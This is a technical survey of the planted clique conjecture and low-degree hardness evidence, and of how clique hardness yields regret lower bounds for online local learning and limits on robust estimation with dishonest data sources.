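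$$\text{Adv}_{\le D}=\max_{\deg f\le D}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{planted}}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{random}}[f]}{\sqrt{\text{Var}_{\text{random}}[f]}}$$

If this quantity, the low-degree advantage, stays bounded as n grows, no polynomial of that degree separates the two cleanly.

The calculation assigns each pair of vertices the value +1 if it has an edge and −1 if it doesn't, then multiplies the values together for each set of pairs. In a random graph, each product has mean 0 and variance 1, and products for different sets are uncorrelated. The best polynomial therefore weights each product by its mean in the planted graph, and the squared advantage is the sum of the squares of those means.

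Suppose a set of pairs touches v vertices. With probability about (k/n)^v, all v vertices are in the planted clique and the product is 1. Otherwise, at least one pair is still a coin toss, so the product averages 0. The planted mean is therefore about (k/n)^v.

A given shape, such as a triangle, can sit in about n^v/s places in the graph, where s is the number of ways to rearrange its vertices without changing the shape (6 for a triangle). Its total contribution to the squared advantage is

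$$\frac{n^v}{s}\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{2v}=\frac{1}{s}\left(\frac{k^2}{n}\right)^{v}$$

The square root arises because each extra vertex multiplies the contribution by k²/n, apart from the change in s, and k²/n exceeds 1 exactly when k exceeds √n. The table gives approximate contributions for 10,000 users.

| Shape | Contribution, with x = k²/n | Ring of 25 | Ring of 50 | Ring of 100 | Ring of 200 |
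|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single edge | x²/2 | 0.002 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 8 |
| Two edges sharing a vertex | x³/2 | 0.0001 | 0.008 | 0.5 | 32 |
| Triangle | x³/6 | 0.00004 | 0.003 | 0.17 | 11 |
| All trees on four vertices | 2x⁴/3 | 0.00001 | 0.003 | 0.67 | 171 |

For a ring of 50, the single-edge entry is 0.03, and its square root is about 0.17. This is the same ratio as in the edge-counting test, where the ring adds 610 edges and the standard deviation is 3,500.

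Near √n, the number of available shapes also matters. Each vertex added to a tree multiplies the combined contribution of all trees by roughly e·k²/n (e ≈ 2.72), so the contribution grows with tree size if k is above √(n/e), or 0.61√n, which is the limit of the message-passing algorithm. Kunisky and Mao reach 0.332√n by counting a richer family of shapes, which replaces e with 9.07. For the ring of 50, the factor is 0.68 with trees, so larger trees add less and less, but it is 2.3 with the richer family.

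If k is n^(1/2−ε), no constant of this kind helps, because each vertex multiplies the contribution by n^(−2ε), which shrinks towards zero as n grows. There are enough shapes to compensate only when their number of edges approaches (log n)². Some polynomials of that degree do detect the clique. One counts all cliques of a size slightly above 2 log₂ n, but computing it directly amounts to exhaustive search.

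Theorists usually use polynomials of degree slightly above log n, such as (log n)^(1+c) for a small constant c > 0, as a stand-in for polynomial-time algorithms. The degree must be at least about log n to cover tests based on eigenvalues. At these degrees, the advantage vanishes for cliques of size n^(1/2−ε). *Low-degree lower bounds via almost orthonormal bases* (2025) notes proofs of low-degree hardness for both detecting a small clique and identifying its members.

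The method's main attraction is its record on other problems. In *Rigorous Implications of the Low-Degree Heuristic*, Hsieh, Kane and colleagues (2026) list planted colourings, dense subgraphs, sparse principal component analysis and several other problems for which its predictions match the best known algorithms. They also point out that a vanishing advantage had been shown to rule out little. A vanishing advantage means that low-degree polynomials have nearly the same average on both kinds of graph, relative to their usual fluctuation, but their values might still differ in other ways.

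Hsieh and colleagues closed part of this gap. For symmetric matrices with Gaussian noise, they proved that if the advantage vanishes at a suitable degree, then adding a little extra noise rules out any test based on counting copies of one fixed-size subgraph. The proof would have to extend to subgraphs with about log n vertices to cover eigenvalue tests, and whether it can is still open.

### Algebraic algorithms and the low-degree conjecture

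The statistical query, sum-of-squares and low-degree polynomial frameworks all fail to capture Gaussian elimination, and under suitable assumptions they are formally connected. Their shared √n threshold for clique size is therefore weaker evidence of hardness than three unrelated arguments would be.

The low-degree method fails badly on linear equations modulo 2, where the task is to distinguish equations with random right-hand sides from equations that share a hidden solution. Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) note in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* that the low-degree advantage is zero even at degrees proportional to n, although Gaussian elimination solves the problem in polynomial time.

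The standard defence was that Gaussian elimination fails if even a tiny fraction of the equations is corrupted. In a 2018 doctoral thesis, Hopkins therefore conjectured that the low-degree method is reliable under three conditions. Relabelling the vertices must not change the planted distribution, each edge of the comparison graph must be an independent coin toss, and the algorithm must still work after a fixed fraction of the edges are re-tossed. In its general form, the conjecture says that if the advantage stays bounded up to degree D, no algorithm can succeed in far fewer than n^D steps.

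Buhai and colleagues refuted the general form of the conjecture. They encoded a secret polynomial in a graph using an error-correcting code and then shuffled the vertices. The low-degree advantage is zero up to a degree close to n, so the conjecture implies a nearly exponential running time. But an algorithm can recover the secret despite the noise in n^(O(log n)) steps by list-decoding, which returns a short list of candidates that includes the correct one.

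They also constructed two distributions of matrices that can be told apart by their largest eigenvalue but not by low-degree polynomials. The matrix entries are not independent, so the example falls outside Hopkins's conditions, but it undermines the common belief that low-degree polynomials can match every simple eigenvalue test.

The 2025 counterexample did not weaken the polynomial-time prediction for planted clique, because exhaustive search already finds planted cliques in n^(O(log n)) steps. *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) came closer to doing so. It gives symmetric random graphs whose low-degree advantage is zero for degrees up to any chosen power of log n, and a test that takes only about n² steps and tolerates a small fixed rate of noise.

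In Mao's construction, each vertex has a hidden vector, and a random algebraic rule determines from two vertices' vectors whether they share an edge. Any small set of edges looks exactly like coin tosses. The test picks a number of reference vertices proportional to log n and about √n other vertices, and records which reference vertices each of the others is connected to. It multiplies many combinations of entries within each record, then uses Gaussian elimination to check whether the resulting columns are linearly dependent. They are dependent in Mao's graphs but almost always independent in a random graph.

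These counterexamples remove an argument that planted clique is hard, but they do not provide an algorithm for it. Planted clique meets the symmetry and coin-toss conditions, so anyone who accepted Hopkins's conjecture could conclude from the low-degree calculation that no fast, noise-tolerant algorithm exists. That conclusion no longer follows, and it never covered fragile algorithms that rely on every pair in a perfect clique having an edge. The calculation is still valid, and it rules out every test that thresholds a well-separated low-degree polynomial.

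Mao's test works because one hidden rule generates every edge, but the edges outside a planted clique follow no such rule. In the example with 10,000 users, each ring member's row in the table of agreements contains 9,950 independent coin tosses, so the 50 rows are almost certainly linearly independent and plain Gaussian elimination finds nothing unusual. A better algebraic method might still find the ring. Mao suggests repairing the conjecture by excluding algebraic structure that remains detectable after noise, but defining that condition is an open problem.

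### The conjecture in December 2026

As of early December 2026, there was no sign that anyone had refuted the planted clique conjecture. In September, Kunisky and Mao wrote that no polynomial-time algorithm was known for cliques that grow more slowly than √n. In November, *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* still relied on a strong form of the conjecture, along with an assumption about noisy linear equations.

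All recent progress has been on finding cliques whose size is a constant multiple of √n. With the best current algorithms, each halving of the clique size multiplies the running time by roughly n, or about 10,000 when there are 10,000 users.

Hirahara and Shimizu proved equivalences that include versions in which the algorithm finds the clique only with some non-negligible probability, so even an unreliable algorithm could refute most forms of the conjecture at once.

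### Two hypotheses that fell in October 2026

Two other standard assumptions looked about as safe until October 2026. The 3SUM hypothesis was that checking whether any three of n numbers add up to zero takes essentially n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths hypothesis was that finding the distance between every two points in an n-point network takes essentially n³ steps.

In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses with algorithms that take about n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps, respectively. Claude, an AI model developed by Anthropic, discovered the central algorithm and checked the main results in the proof assistant Lean.

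Much of the evidence for these hypotheses was of the same kind as the evidence for planted clique. Researchers had proved that 3SUM needs on the order of n² steps if an algorithm can only test linear combinations of three numbers at a time, and that shortest paths need on the order of n³ steps if an algorithm can only add numbers and take minimums. The new algorithms are not restricted in these ways. They convert the numbers into unweighted graphs and count triangles by multiplying integer matrices.

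Decades of unsuccessful attempts had also seemed to support the hypotheses. Yet the new method builds on an identity Schönhage published in 1981 and an algorithm Coppersmith published in 1982. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed.

Problems equivalent to 3SUM or shortest paths now have faster algorithms. Problems known only to be at least as hard as one of the two still have no faster algorithm, but the refutations removed the reason to think they are hard. For example, we don't know whether an algorithm can find three points on a common line among n points in the plane in substantially fewer than n² steps.

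Every conditional lower bound, including those based on planted clique, depends on an assumption that could be false. If someone discovered a fast algorithm for finding small planted cliques, the reductions to learning problems would no longer be evidence that fast learners don't exist, but they wouldn't provide a fast learner either.

The planted clique conjecture is less vulnerable to small algorithmic improvements than the 3SUM hypothesis was. The 3SUM hypothesis specified an exact exponent for the running time, so lowering that exponent from 2 to 1.9992 was enough to refute it. To refute the basic planted clique conjecture, an algorithm would have to reduce the exponent from one that grows like log n to a constant.

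Stronger versions of the conjecture are easier to refute. Under the "strongish" conjecture of Manurangsi, Rubinstein and Schramm, the exponent must grow in proportion to log n. An algorithm whose exponent grew like the square root of log n would refute this version but not the basic conjecture.

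## The proof that lower regret would find hidden cliques

The planted clique conjecture is about detection and recovery, but in 2015 four researchers linked it to regret in a problem called online local learning. They proved that anyone who had a fast learner with low enough regret could detect small planted cliques from the learner's score alone. The theorem matters when items can have many labels. If the only labels are "honest" and "dishonest", a fast algorithm already achieves the best possible regret up to a constant factor.

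### Online local learning

Christiano (2014), in *Online Local Learning via Semidefinite Programming*, defined the problem. There are n items and L possible labels. In each round the learner receives two items and chooses a label for each, possibly at random. It then sees the payoff, between −1 and 1, of every pair of labels it could have chosen, and it collects the payoff of its own pair. An adversary picks the items and the payoffs. The benchmark is the best fixed labelling ℓ, which gives each item one label for the whole game:

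$$\text{Regret}=\max_{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{T}P_t\big(\ell(i_t),\ell(j_t)\big)\;-\;\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}P_t(a_t,b_t)$$

Here i_t and j_t are the two items in round t, a_t and b_t are the labels the learner gives them, and P_t is the payoff function for that round. The items might be users labeled "honest" or "dishonest", or sports teams labeled with their places in a ranking.

With unlimited computing time, a learner could treat each of the Lⁿ labellings as an expert, as it could with each of the 2ⁿ possible honest sets, and keep its regret to order √(nT log L). A fast algorithm can't track that many experts one by one.

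A fast algorithm also cannot compute the best labelling after the fact. Suppose some pairs of users have quarrelled, and we want to divide the users into two camps that split as many of these pairs as possible. This is the max-cut problem, which is NP-hard. In *Open Problem*, Christiano (2014) asked whether such obstacles prevent good predictions.

For two labels they don't, because the learner's answers don't have to fit any single labelling. If three users have all quarrelled with one another, any division into two camps splits at most two of the three pairs, an average of 2/3. A learner asked about one pair at a time can answer "different camps" every time and be right about all three.

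A learner that always answered from a real labelling would face the full difficulty of max-cut. One could keep giving it pairs drawn at random from the same list until its average regret was close to zero. By then it would be using nearly optimal labellings, which are also NP-hard to find.

### The log-determinant algorithm

Christiano's algorithm replaces the distribution over all labellings with a matrix M that has one row and one column for each combination of an item and a label. The entry in row (i, a) and column (j, b) is the learner's probability of giving item i label a and item j label b. With 10,000 users and two labels, the matrix has 400 million entries, which is large but far smaller than 2^10,000. Each round has four steps:

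1. Among all permitted matrices, find the one that maximises the total payoff it would have earned so far, multiplied by a learning rate η, plus a stabilising term, log det(LM + I).
2. Receive two items and look up the block of M that belongs to them, which has one entry for each pair of labels.
3. Draw a pair of labels with the probabilities in that block.
4. Observe the payoffs for all pairs of labels and add them to the record.

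A permitted matrix has no negative entries or eigenvalues, and the entries in each block add up to 1. Step 1 is therefore a semidefinite program with a concave objective, which a computer can solve in polynomial time.

The eigenvalue condition forces the answers about different pairs to be partly consistent. Without it, the matrix could hold unrelated answers for each pair, and the learner would learn nothing about one pair from another. Regret would then be of order √(n²T), which for 10,000 users is 100 times √(nT). In the example of the three quarrelling users, a matrix without the condition can put every pair in different camps with certainty. With the condition, the three pairs' probabilities of being in different camps can all be as high as 3/4, but no higher. This is still above the 2/3 that a real division can reach, so competing with the best permitted matrix is at least as hard as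 competing with the best labelling.

The stabilising term stops the learner from changing its answers too sharply. A learner that always gave the answer that would have worked best so far could lose about half the rounds to an adversary who kept changing which answer looked best. Learning algorithms often prevent this by favouring distributions with high entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. But M may not correspond to any actual distribution over labellings, so it may have no entropy in the usual sense.

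Christiano's solution was to use the entropy of a Gaussian distribution instead. Any matrix without negative eigenvalues is the table of second moments of some set of Gaussian variables, here one for each item and label. Among all distributions with those second moments, the Gaussian has the highest entropy, which is half the logarithm of the matrix's determinant plus a constant. The log determinant is therefore an easily computed upper estimate of the missing entropy.

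Such an algorithm has regret of order √(DγT), where D is the range of the stabilising term and γ measures how strongly one round's payoffs can move the matrix. Christiano showed that D is at most nL and that γ is at most of order L², which gives regret of order √(nL³T).

*Label optimal regret bounds for online local learning* (Awasthi, Charikar and colleagues, 2015) analysed the same algorithm more precisely. Christiano had bounded γ indirectly, by comparing Gaussian distributions. Awasthi and colleagues found an explicit formula for the inverse of the term's second derivatives, so the bound on γ depends only on the sum of the entries in one block of LM + I. That sum is at most 2L, and γ is at most the square of the sum divided by L², so γ is at most 4. The regret is therefore of order √(nLT).

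The remaining factor of L comes from the Gaussian, which treats "user 17 has label 3" and "user 17 has label 5" as separate variables, although a user can have only one label. With 100 items and 400 labels, the true entropy is at most 100 × log 400, or about 600, while the log determinant can reach about 28,000. Christiano thought it quite likely that a better stabilising term would reduce the regret to √(nT log L). Awasthi and colleagues then showed that no fast algorithm can come close to that bound if the planted clique conjecture is true.

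For two labels, the algorithm removed a factor of √(log n) from the best earlier bound for online max-cut, which Hazan, Kale and Shalev-Shwartz had proved. In a recommendation system, this means the number of rounds a user waits for good recommendations doesn't grow with the number of other users. In *A generalised log-determinant regularizer for online semi-definite programming and its applications* (2020), Liu, Moridomi and colleagues later used a version of the log determinant to remove a logarithmic factor from the error bound for filling in missing entries of a matrix, such as unknown ratings.

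### How a learner's score reveals a clique

The reduction turns a graph into a game for the learner. It divides the vertices into groups of equal size. Each group is an item, and the vertices in the group are that item's possible labels, so a labelling picks one vertex from each group. The learner sees each pair of groups once and scores 1 if an edge joins the two vertices it picks, and 0 otherwise.

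Suppose a graph has 40,000 vertices in 100 groups of 400, and a hidden clique has exactly one vertex in each group. The game has one round for each pair of groups, so it lasts 4,950 rounds. The labelling that picks the clique's vertex in every group scores 4,950, because all the clique's vertices are connected to one another.

In a purely random graph, no learner can expect to score more than half of that, or 2,475, with a standard deviation of about 35. Whichever two vertices it picks, the chance of an edge between them is one half, regardless of what it has seen before. Giving inconsistent answers doesn't help here, although it did with max-cut. The argument works only if each pair of groups comes up just once. If a pair came up again, the learner could remember which vertices had edges between them and score 1 even in a random graph.

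Leaving out constant factors, a learner with unlimited computing time has a regret of √(100 × 4,950 × log 400), or about 1,720. It would score at least 3,230 when the clique is present, far more than any learner would score in a random graph, so its score would reveal the clique. The bound for the fast algorithm is √(100 × 400 × 4,950), or about 14,100, which is more than the best possible score of 4,950 and so guarantees nothing about the algorithm's score.

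Awasthi and colleagues divide the vertices into groups at random, so some groups may contain no clique vertices. If 100 clique vertices fell at random into 100 groups, about 37 groups would contain none. Their construction therefore uses ten times as many clique vertices as groups, which reduces each group's chance of containing none to about 1 in 22,000. With 40,000 vertices and 100 groups, the clique would then need 1,000 members, five times the square root of 40,000, and simple tests would find it. Keeping the clique at half the square root of the number of vertices requires a larger graph.

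| | One clique vertex in each group | Proportions used by Awasthi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Groups (items) | 100 | 100 |
| Vertices in each group (labels) | 400 | 40,000 |
| Vertices in the graph | 40,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Square root of that number | 200 | 2,000 |
| Size of the clique | 100 | 1,000 |
| Expected score in a random graph | 2,475 | 2,475 |
| Score of the clique's labelling | 4,950 | 4,950 |
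| Regret with unlimited computing | 1,720 | 2,290 |
| Regret bound for the fast algorithm | 14,100 | 141,000 |

Lai's (2015) master's thesis on the same results, *Label Optimal Regret Bounds for Online Local Learning*, uses a variant in which the number of clique vertices per group grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, so every group almost certainly contains at least one. This simplifies the proof but slightly weakens the bound.

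The square root of the number of vertices comes from the fast algorithm's bound, √(nLT). This bound is smaller than the number of rounds T only if T is larger than nL, the number of vertices in the graph. Since T is about n²/2, the number of groups n must be larger than about 1.4 times the square root of the number of vertices. The clique's size is proportional to n, so the bound guarantees something only when the clique's size is at least on the order of that square root, which is also the size at which fast algorithms for finding cliques start to work.

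A fast learner with a slightly better dependence on L, such as regret √(nL^(1−δ)T) for some fixed δ > 0, could be used to detect cliques of size V^(1/2−δ/6) in graphs with V vertices, which the conjecture rules out. The detection algorithm would run the learner many times on the same graph, average its scores, and answer "clique" if the average was more than 1 per cent above the random level.

Neither column of the table is a hard case. Each clique's size is half the square root of the number of vertices, and the algorithm of Kunisky and Mao finds cliques down to about a third of the square root in large graphs. The theorem is about how regret grows, so it doesn't set a minimum regret for a platform of any particular size.

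### The version with sparser groups

Exhaustive search finds planted cliques in quasi-polynomial time, so the clique reduction can't rule out a better learner that also takes quasi-polynomial time. Awasthi and colleagues therefore gave a second reduction, from the planted dense subgraph problem. In the cases they use, edges are rare throughout the graph but more common inside the hidden group, and the best known algorithm takes nearly exponential time.

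For example, suppose a graph has a million vertices and a background edge rate of 3.2 per cent, but a hidden set of about 500 vertices has edges within it at a rate of 15.5 per cent. Each hidden vertex has about 62 extra edges, only a third of a standard deviation, so counting edges won't identify the set. The learning game has 50 groups of 20,000 vertices and 1,225 rounds. A labelling that picks a hidden vertex from every group scores about 190, while any learner scores about 39 if there is no hidden set. A learner with regret well below 150 would therefore reveal the hidden set by scoring well above 39.

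If edge rates fell at the same pace as the graph grew, the theorem would rule out polynomial-time learners with regret √(nL^0.33·T). To get the exponent of L close to 1, Awasthi and colleagues use edge rates that fall much more slowly. They then reach the same conclusion as for cliques, that no polynomial-time learner achieves regret √(nL^(1−δ)T) for any fixed δ > 0.

This version rests on a conjecture of Awasthi and colleagues' own. They support it by noting that eigenvalue tests fail in these cases and that other researchers had already relied on similar assumptions in work on public-key encryption and financial derivatives. Even a learner that took more than polynomial time, but much less than exponential, would beat the best known algorithm for dense subgraphs.

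### Why the penalty disappears with two labels

The fast algorithm's regret bound is larger than the one achievable with unlimited computing by a factor of √(L/log L), again ignoring constants. This factor is about 33 for 10,000 labels and 4.7 for 100 labels, but only 1.7 for two. Christiano's thesis remarks that a qualitative improvement on the local-learning bound would require finding planted cliques smaller than the square root of the number of vertices. That is true of the bound's dependence on the number of labels. For two labels, only the constant can be improved, because no algorithm, however slow, can do better than order √(nT).

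The theorem therefore doesn't show that computational limits harm honest users when the learner only has to sort users into honest and dishonest. It would matter to a platform that sorted its users into, say, 400 types and had a separate, arbitrary payoff for each pair of types.

Even with many labels, the penalty applies only to the worst payoffs. In the ranking problem, each team's label is its place in the ranking, so there are as many labels as teams, and the log-determinant algorithm's regret is of order √(n²T). Lai points out that the earlier algorithm by Hazan, Kale and Shalev-Shwartz achieves √(nT log³ n), close to the best possible √(nT log n). It can do this because the payoffs depend only on which of the two labels is higher.

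The number of labels also does not matter if the payoff depends only on whether two users are in the same cluster. Christiano's thesis handles this case with a matrix that has one row per user and records the probability that each pair is in the same cluster. The thesis's algorithms for protecting honest users also use this kind of matrix.

### What two-label regret can reveal

A separate calculation shows why the argument about scores can't produce a similar theorem for two labels. Suppose each pair of 10,000 users rates exactly one product in common, and the labels are "in the group" and "outside". If the learner labels both users "in the group", it gains 1 when their ratings match and loses 1 when they don't. If it labels either user "outside", its payoff is 0. The ratings of users with independent opinions match half the time, so without a hidden group every learner's expected payoff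 is 0.

A learner that labels everyone correctly gains k(k−1)/2 from a ring of k users who always agree. With N = 10,000 users and about 50 million rounds, a regret of √(NT) is about 707,000. The learner gains 1,225 from a ring of 50 and 4,950 from a ring of 100, both far below the regret. The gain exceeds the regret only once the ring has about 1,190 members. With the constants in Christiano's thesis, the regret bound for two labels is about 2.35 times √(NT), which raises the required size to about 1,800.

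| Users | Ring large enough to stand out from chance | Square root of the number of users | Ring worth more than √(NT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 22 | 100 | 1,190 |
| 1,000,000 | 34 | 1,000 | 37,600 |
| Growth with N | 2 log₂ N | N^(1/2) | N^(3/4) |

The first of these sizes is roughly the statistical threshold, below which no method can identify the ring, as Wein notes. Fast algorithms start to work at roughly the second. Between the second and the third, they can find the ring, but a regret bound of order √(NT) is too weak to guarantee that the learner gains anything from the ring. Other fast algorithms can already find any ring that a learner with this bound is sure to reveal, so a fast learner with this regret doesn't contradict the planted clique conjecture.

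The guarantee is too weak to ensure that the learner finds a ring of 1,000, because it has to cover every possible group and every sequence of payoffs. This keeps it on the order of √(NT) however fast the computer is. Random noise in the learner's total gain is at most about 7,000, which is too small to hide a ring of that size. A particular learner may do much better than its guarantee when the data contain a simple ring.

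The same numbers apply when the group is honest. If 500 honest traders are the only ones who reliably deal well with each other, recognising them is worth about 125,000 if each pair meets once. A learner could miss all of that and still satisfy its regret bound. For a group of 5,000, the value is 12.5 million, and a learner with a regret of 707,000 would still get at least 94 per cent of it.

The guarantee strengthens slowly as meetings increase. If each pair meets m times, the necessary group size shrinks by a factor of the fourth root of m. Sixteen meetings per pair halve it to about 600, and reducing it to 100 takes 20,000. With far fewer meetings, a platform could find a perfectly consistent ring by checking pairs one at a time. After 30 shared products, the chance that two independent users have agreed on all of them is about one in a billion, so a coincidental match is unlikely even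 among 50 million pairs.

### Rounds that involve three or more users

A computational penalty may return even with two labels if each payoff depends on more than two users. For example, a delivery might go well only if the buyer, the seller and the courier are all honest. With unlimited computing time, regret is still of order √(nT) for any fixed number of users per round.

The known fast method treats each pair of users as a single item. For rounds with three users, this gives about n² items and regret of order √(n²T). According to Lai, Christiano showed that sum-of-squares programs (the Lasserre hierarchy) of any fixed degree can't achieve regret much below √(n^(3/2)·T).

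Lai also describes a link to planted constraint problems, in which an algorithm must detect a hidden assignment from random conditions, each on three variables. A fast learner with regret √(cT) would solve such a problem with about c conditions. The best known algorithms need about n^(3/2) conditions, but a fast learner that matched the regret possible with unlimited computing would need only about n. For n = 10,000 users, regret of √(n^(3/2)·T) would be 10 times what is statistically necessary, and the known method's bound is 100 times what is necessary.

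### Later lower bounds from planted problems

Awasthi and colleagues noted that computational lower bounds for online learning were rare and hoped their ideas would lead to more. Most later results based on planted problems concern quantities other than an online learner's regret. For example, *Feeling the Bern* (2016) uses the planted clique conjecture to show a limit on how well any polynomial-time method can adapt to hidden structure when estimating pairwise comparison probabilities.

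*Barriers to Welfare Maximization with No-Regret Learning* (2024) concerns games in which every player learns. If all players have low regret, their average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a distribution over outcomes in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. Some of these equilibria are much better than others for the players as a whole. Under the planted clique conjecture, finding a nearly optimal one takes n^(Ω(log n)) steps if it may mix only a few outcomes, as happens when learning lasts only a few rounds. The players can still reach low regret quickly, but it is hard for them to reach an outcome that is good for the whole group.

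*Computational Lower Bounds for Regret Minimization in Normal-Form Games* (2024) also studies learning in games. For low-precision equilibria, it starts from a proof that sum-of-squares programs fail to rule out large cliques in random graphs. This evidence is narrower because it covers only one family of algorithms, but it doesn't depend on the planted clique conjecture.

The closest successor to the 2015 theorem is *Tracking a Small Set of Experts in Online Convex Optimization* (Assos, Brahmbhatt and Hazan, October 2026). It studies a learner that chooses a point with d coordinates in each round and then sees a convex loss function. The benchmark may switch points up to s times but keeps returning to the same few. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, proposed the central idea of the reduction, and Assos and colleagues refined it into a stronger bound.

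For exp-concave losses, which have a particular kind of curvature, an algorithm with unlimited computing time can achieve regret of about d + s, where d is the number of coordinates and s is the number of switches. The best known fast algorithm has regret of about ds. Assos and colleagues proved that fast algorithms can't do substantially better than s√d, even if the benchmark uses only two points. If d and s are both 10,000, and ignoring constants and logarithms, these are 20,000 for unlimited computing time, 100 million for the best known fast algorithm and 1 million for the lower bound.

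The proof assumes that planted cliques are hard to find in hypergraphs, where each edge joins several vertices instead of two. In the main version, each edge joins four vertices, and each round uses a set of four vertices. Two of them determine the block of rounds, the third determines the coordinate, and the fourth provides repeated observations of that coordinate. The learner predicts a number for the coordinate, and the true value is +1 if the four vertices form an edge and −1 if they don't.

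Without a clique, every value is a coin toss, and the chance that the learner beats a constant prediction of zero by z or more is at most e^(−z). With a clique of q vertices, some coordinates are more likely to be +1 in certain blocks. A benchmark chosen using the clique could predict a small positive number there and zero everywhere else. When q is just below the square root of the number of vertices, the benchmark's advantage is about q³. The numbers of coordinates and switches are both about q², so q³ is about s√d. A learner with regret much lower than s√d would achieve most of this advantage, and its gain over predicting zero would reveal the clique.

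The penalty depends on the shape of the losses as well as the number of points. For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards in every direction, a fast algorithm already achieves regret of about s. The penalty also comes from tracking switches among points with many coordinates, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to a single honest set that follows one policy throughout.

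## Computational limits on accuracy when some data sources lie

Many systems learn a model or an estimate from a body of reports instead of making a sequence of decisions, so regret doesn't apply to them. Dishonest sources can still make the result less accurate or increase the amount of data needed. The table compares results for unlimited computing time with results for fast algorithms on five such tasks, omitting constant factors.

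| Task | Dishonest sources | Unlimited computing time | Known fast algorithms | Evidence for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn a classifier for each of 1,000 users | 1% | 17 times the data for one user | 1,000 times | A conjecture, supported by an analogy with cliques |
| Estimate 10,000 averages from Gaussian data | 1% | Error 0.01 | Error 0.02 | Failure of algorithms that use only averages |
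| The same, when the data have bounded fourth moments but need not be Gaussian | 1% | Error 0.03 | Error 0.1 | Small-set expansion, a conjecture about graphs |
| The same with Gaussian data, when only 100 of the averages differ from zero | A small fixed share | 900 samples | 10,000 samples | A variant of the planted clique conjecture |
| Estimate how often buyers choose each product, from batches of 100 purchases | 10% | Error 0.01 | Error 0.015 | Failure of algorithms that use only averages |

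The gap in the last row used to be much larger. In 2017, the only algorithms that came close to the best possible error took exponential time.

### One rule, many users

In *Do Outliers Ruin Collaboration?*, Qiao (2018) considers a company that wants speech recognition to work for every user, not just on average. Users have different accents, so each has their own distribution of recordings, but a single unknown rule gives the correct label for every recording. A fraction ε of the n users are dishonest, and they may collude and send any labelled examples. Qiao measures the overhead, which is the total number of examples needed divided by the number needed to learn from one honest user.

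If each of n users learns alone, the overhead is n. If they collaborate and all are honest, it falls to about ln n. *Tight Bounds for Collaborative PAC Learning via Multiplicative Weights* (Chen, Zhang and Zhou, 2018) shows that this overhead is unavoidable unless the users greatly outnumber the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible the set of possible rules is. When a fraction ε of the users are dishonest, Qiao proves that an overhead of about εn + ln n is enough, provided n is at most proportional to the VC dimension. For 1,000 users of whom 10 lie, that is about 17.

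No algorithm can avoid the εn term. Suppose one honest user has unusual recordings, and the other honest users' data don't help the learner label them. Ten dishonest users send the same kind of recordings but each label them by a different random rule. The learner can't tell which of the eleven users is honest, so it has to collect enough data to learn each user's rule separately.

The learner also has to give different users different classifiers. If one user labels a recording "yes" and another labels the same recording "no", one of them is lying, but the learner cannot tell which, however much data it has. It can still give each user a classifier that fits their own examples.

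In each round, Qiao's algorithm looks for one rule that fits all the examples from at least nine tenths of the remaining users, then tests that rule on fresh examples from everyone. Users for whom the rule works are finished and leave, so each round removes at least half of those remaining. Once the dishonest users could make up more than a tenth of those left, the algorithm learns a rule for each remaining user separately.

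Searching for a group takes exponential time. Among 1,000 users there are about 10^140 groups of 900 or more. Even if exactly 10 users were known to be lying, an algorithm that tried excluding every possible set of 10 would have to check about 2.6 × 10^23 sets. Learning for each user separately takes only 1,000 runs of an ordinary learning algorithm.

Qiao conjectures that no fast algorithm does much better than an overhead of n once the number of liars grows like any positive power of n. The supporting argument turns a graph into a set of users, where two users give conflicting labels to the same recording whenever no edge joins their vertices. One rule then fits all of a group's examples exactly when the group is a clique. Zuckerman proved that finding a clique of n^(1−β) vertices is NP-hard for any β < 1, even in a graph whose largest clique contains a constant fraction of the vertices.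 An algorithm that could only find groups of that size would need about n^β rounds.

This argument is weaker when most users are honest. If all conflicts are between pairs of users, a fast algorithm can repeatedly pick two users who conflict and set both aside until no conflicts remain. Each pair contains at least one liar, so with 10 liars among 1,000 users, the algorithm sets aside at most 20 users and leaves at least 980 who all agree with one another. Zuckerman's theorem therefore can't cover graphs in which 90 per cent of the vertices form a clique, unless P equals NP.

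A hard case would need conflicts that appear only when many users' data are combined. Such conflicts can occur with linear classifiers. For example, a straight line may separate the "yes" and "no" examples of any two of three users, while no line separates the examples of all three. Qiao's conjecture may be true for rules like these, but the comparison with cliques is little evidence for it.

### Estimating an average in many dimensions

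Suppose each user rates d products, and the system estimates the honest users' average rating for each one. Honest ratings are independent and Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1, and a fraction ε of the users send arbitrary ratings. The error is the Euclidean distance between the estimated and true lists of averages.

If a fraction ε of users lie, taking the median rating of each of d products limits the error on any one product to about ε, but the errors add up to about ε√d. With 10,000 products and 1 per cent of users lying, the total error is about 1. The Tukey median, a point that is central in every direction at once, has a total error of about ε, or 0.01, however many products there are. No estimator can do better by more than a constant factor, but computing the Tukey median is NP-hard in the worst case. A fast algorithm published in 2016 achieves a total error of about ε√(log(1/ε)),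 or 0.02.

Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2016), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, proved that no polynomial-time statistical query algorithm, meaning one that uses the data only through averages, can improve on this error by more than a constant factor. Such an algorithm needs d^p steps to reach an error of order ε, where p grows with log(1/ε). They also gave an algorithm that reaches an error of order ε in about d^√(log(1/ε)) steps.

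In the hard cases, the true average is shifted slightly in a secret direction. The liars choose their positions along that direction so that the combined data have the same mean, variance and several higher moments as unshifted data. In every perpendicular direction, the data are ordinary Gaussian noise. An algorithm that tests a random direction will almost certainly detect nothing unusual, because there are exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions. It could compare moments in all directions at once, but if the first three match, it has to examine the fourth, which has 10^16 entries for 10,000 products.

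The practical loss is small, because the factor √(log(1/ε)) is about 2 when 1 per cent of users lie and below 4 when one in a million does.

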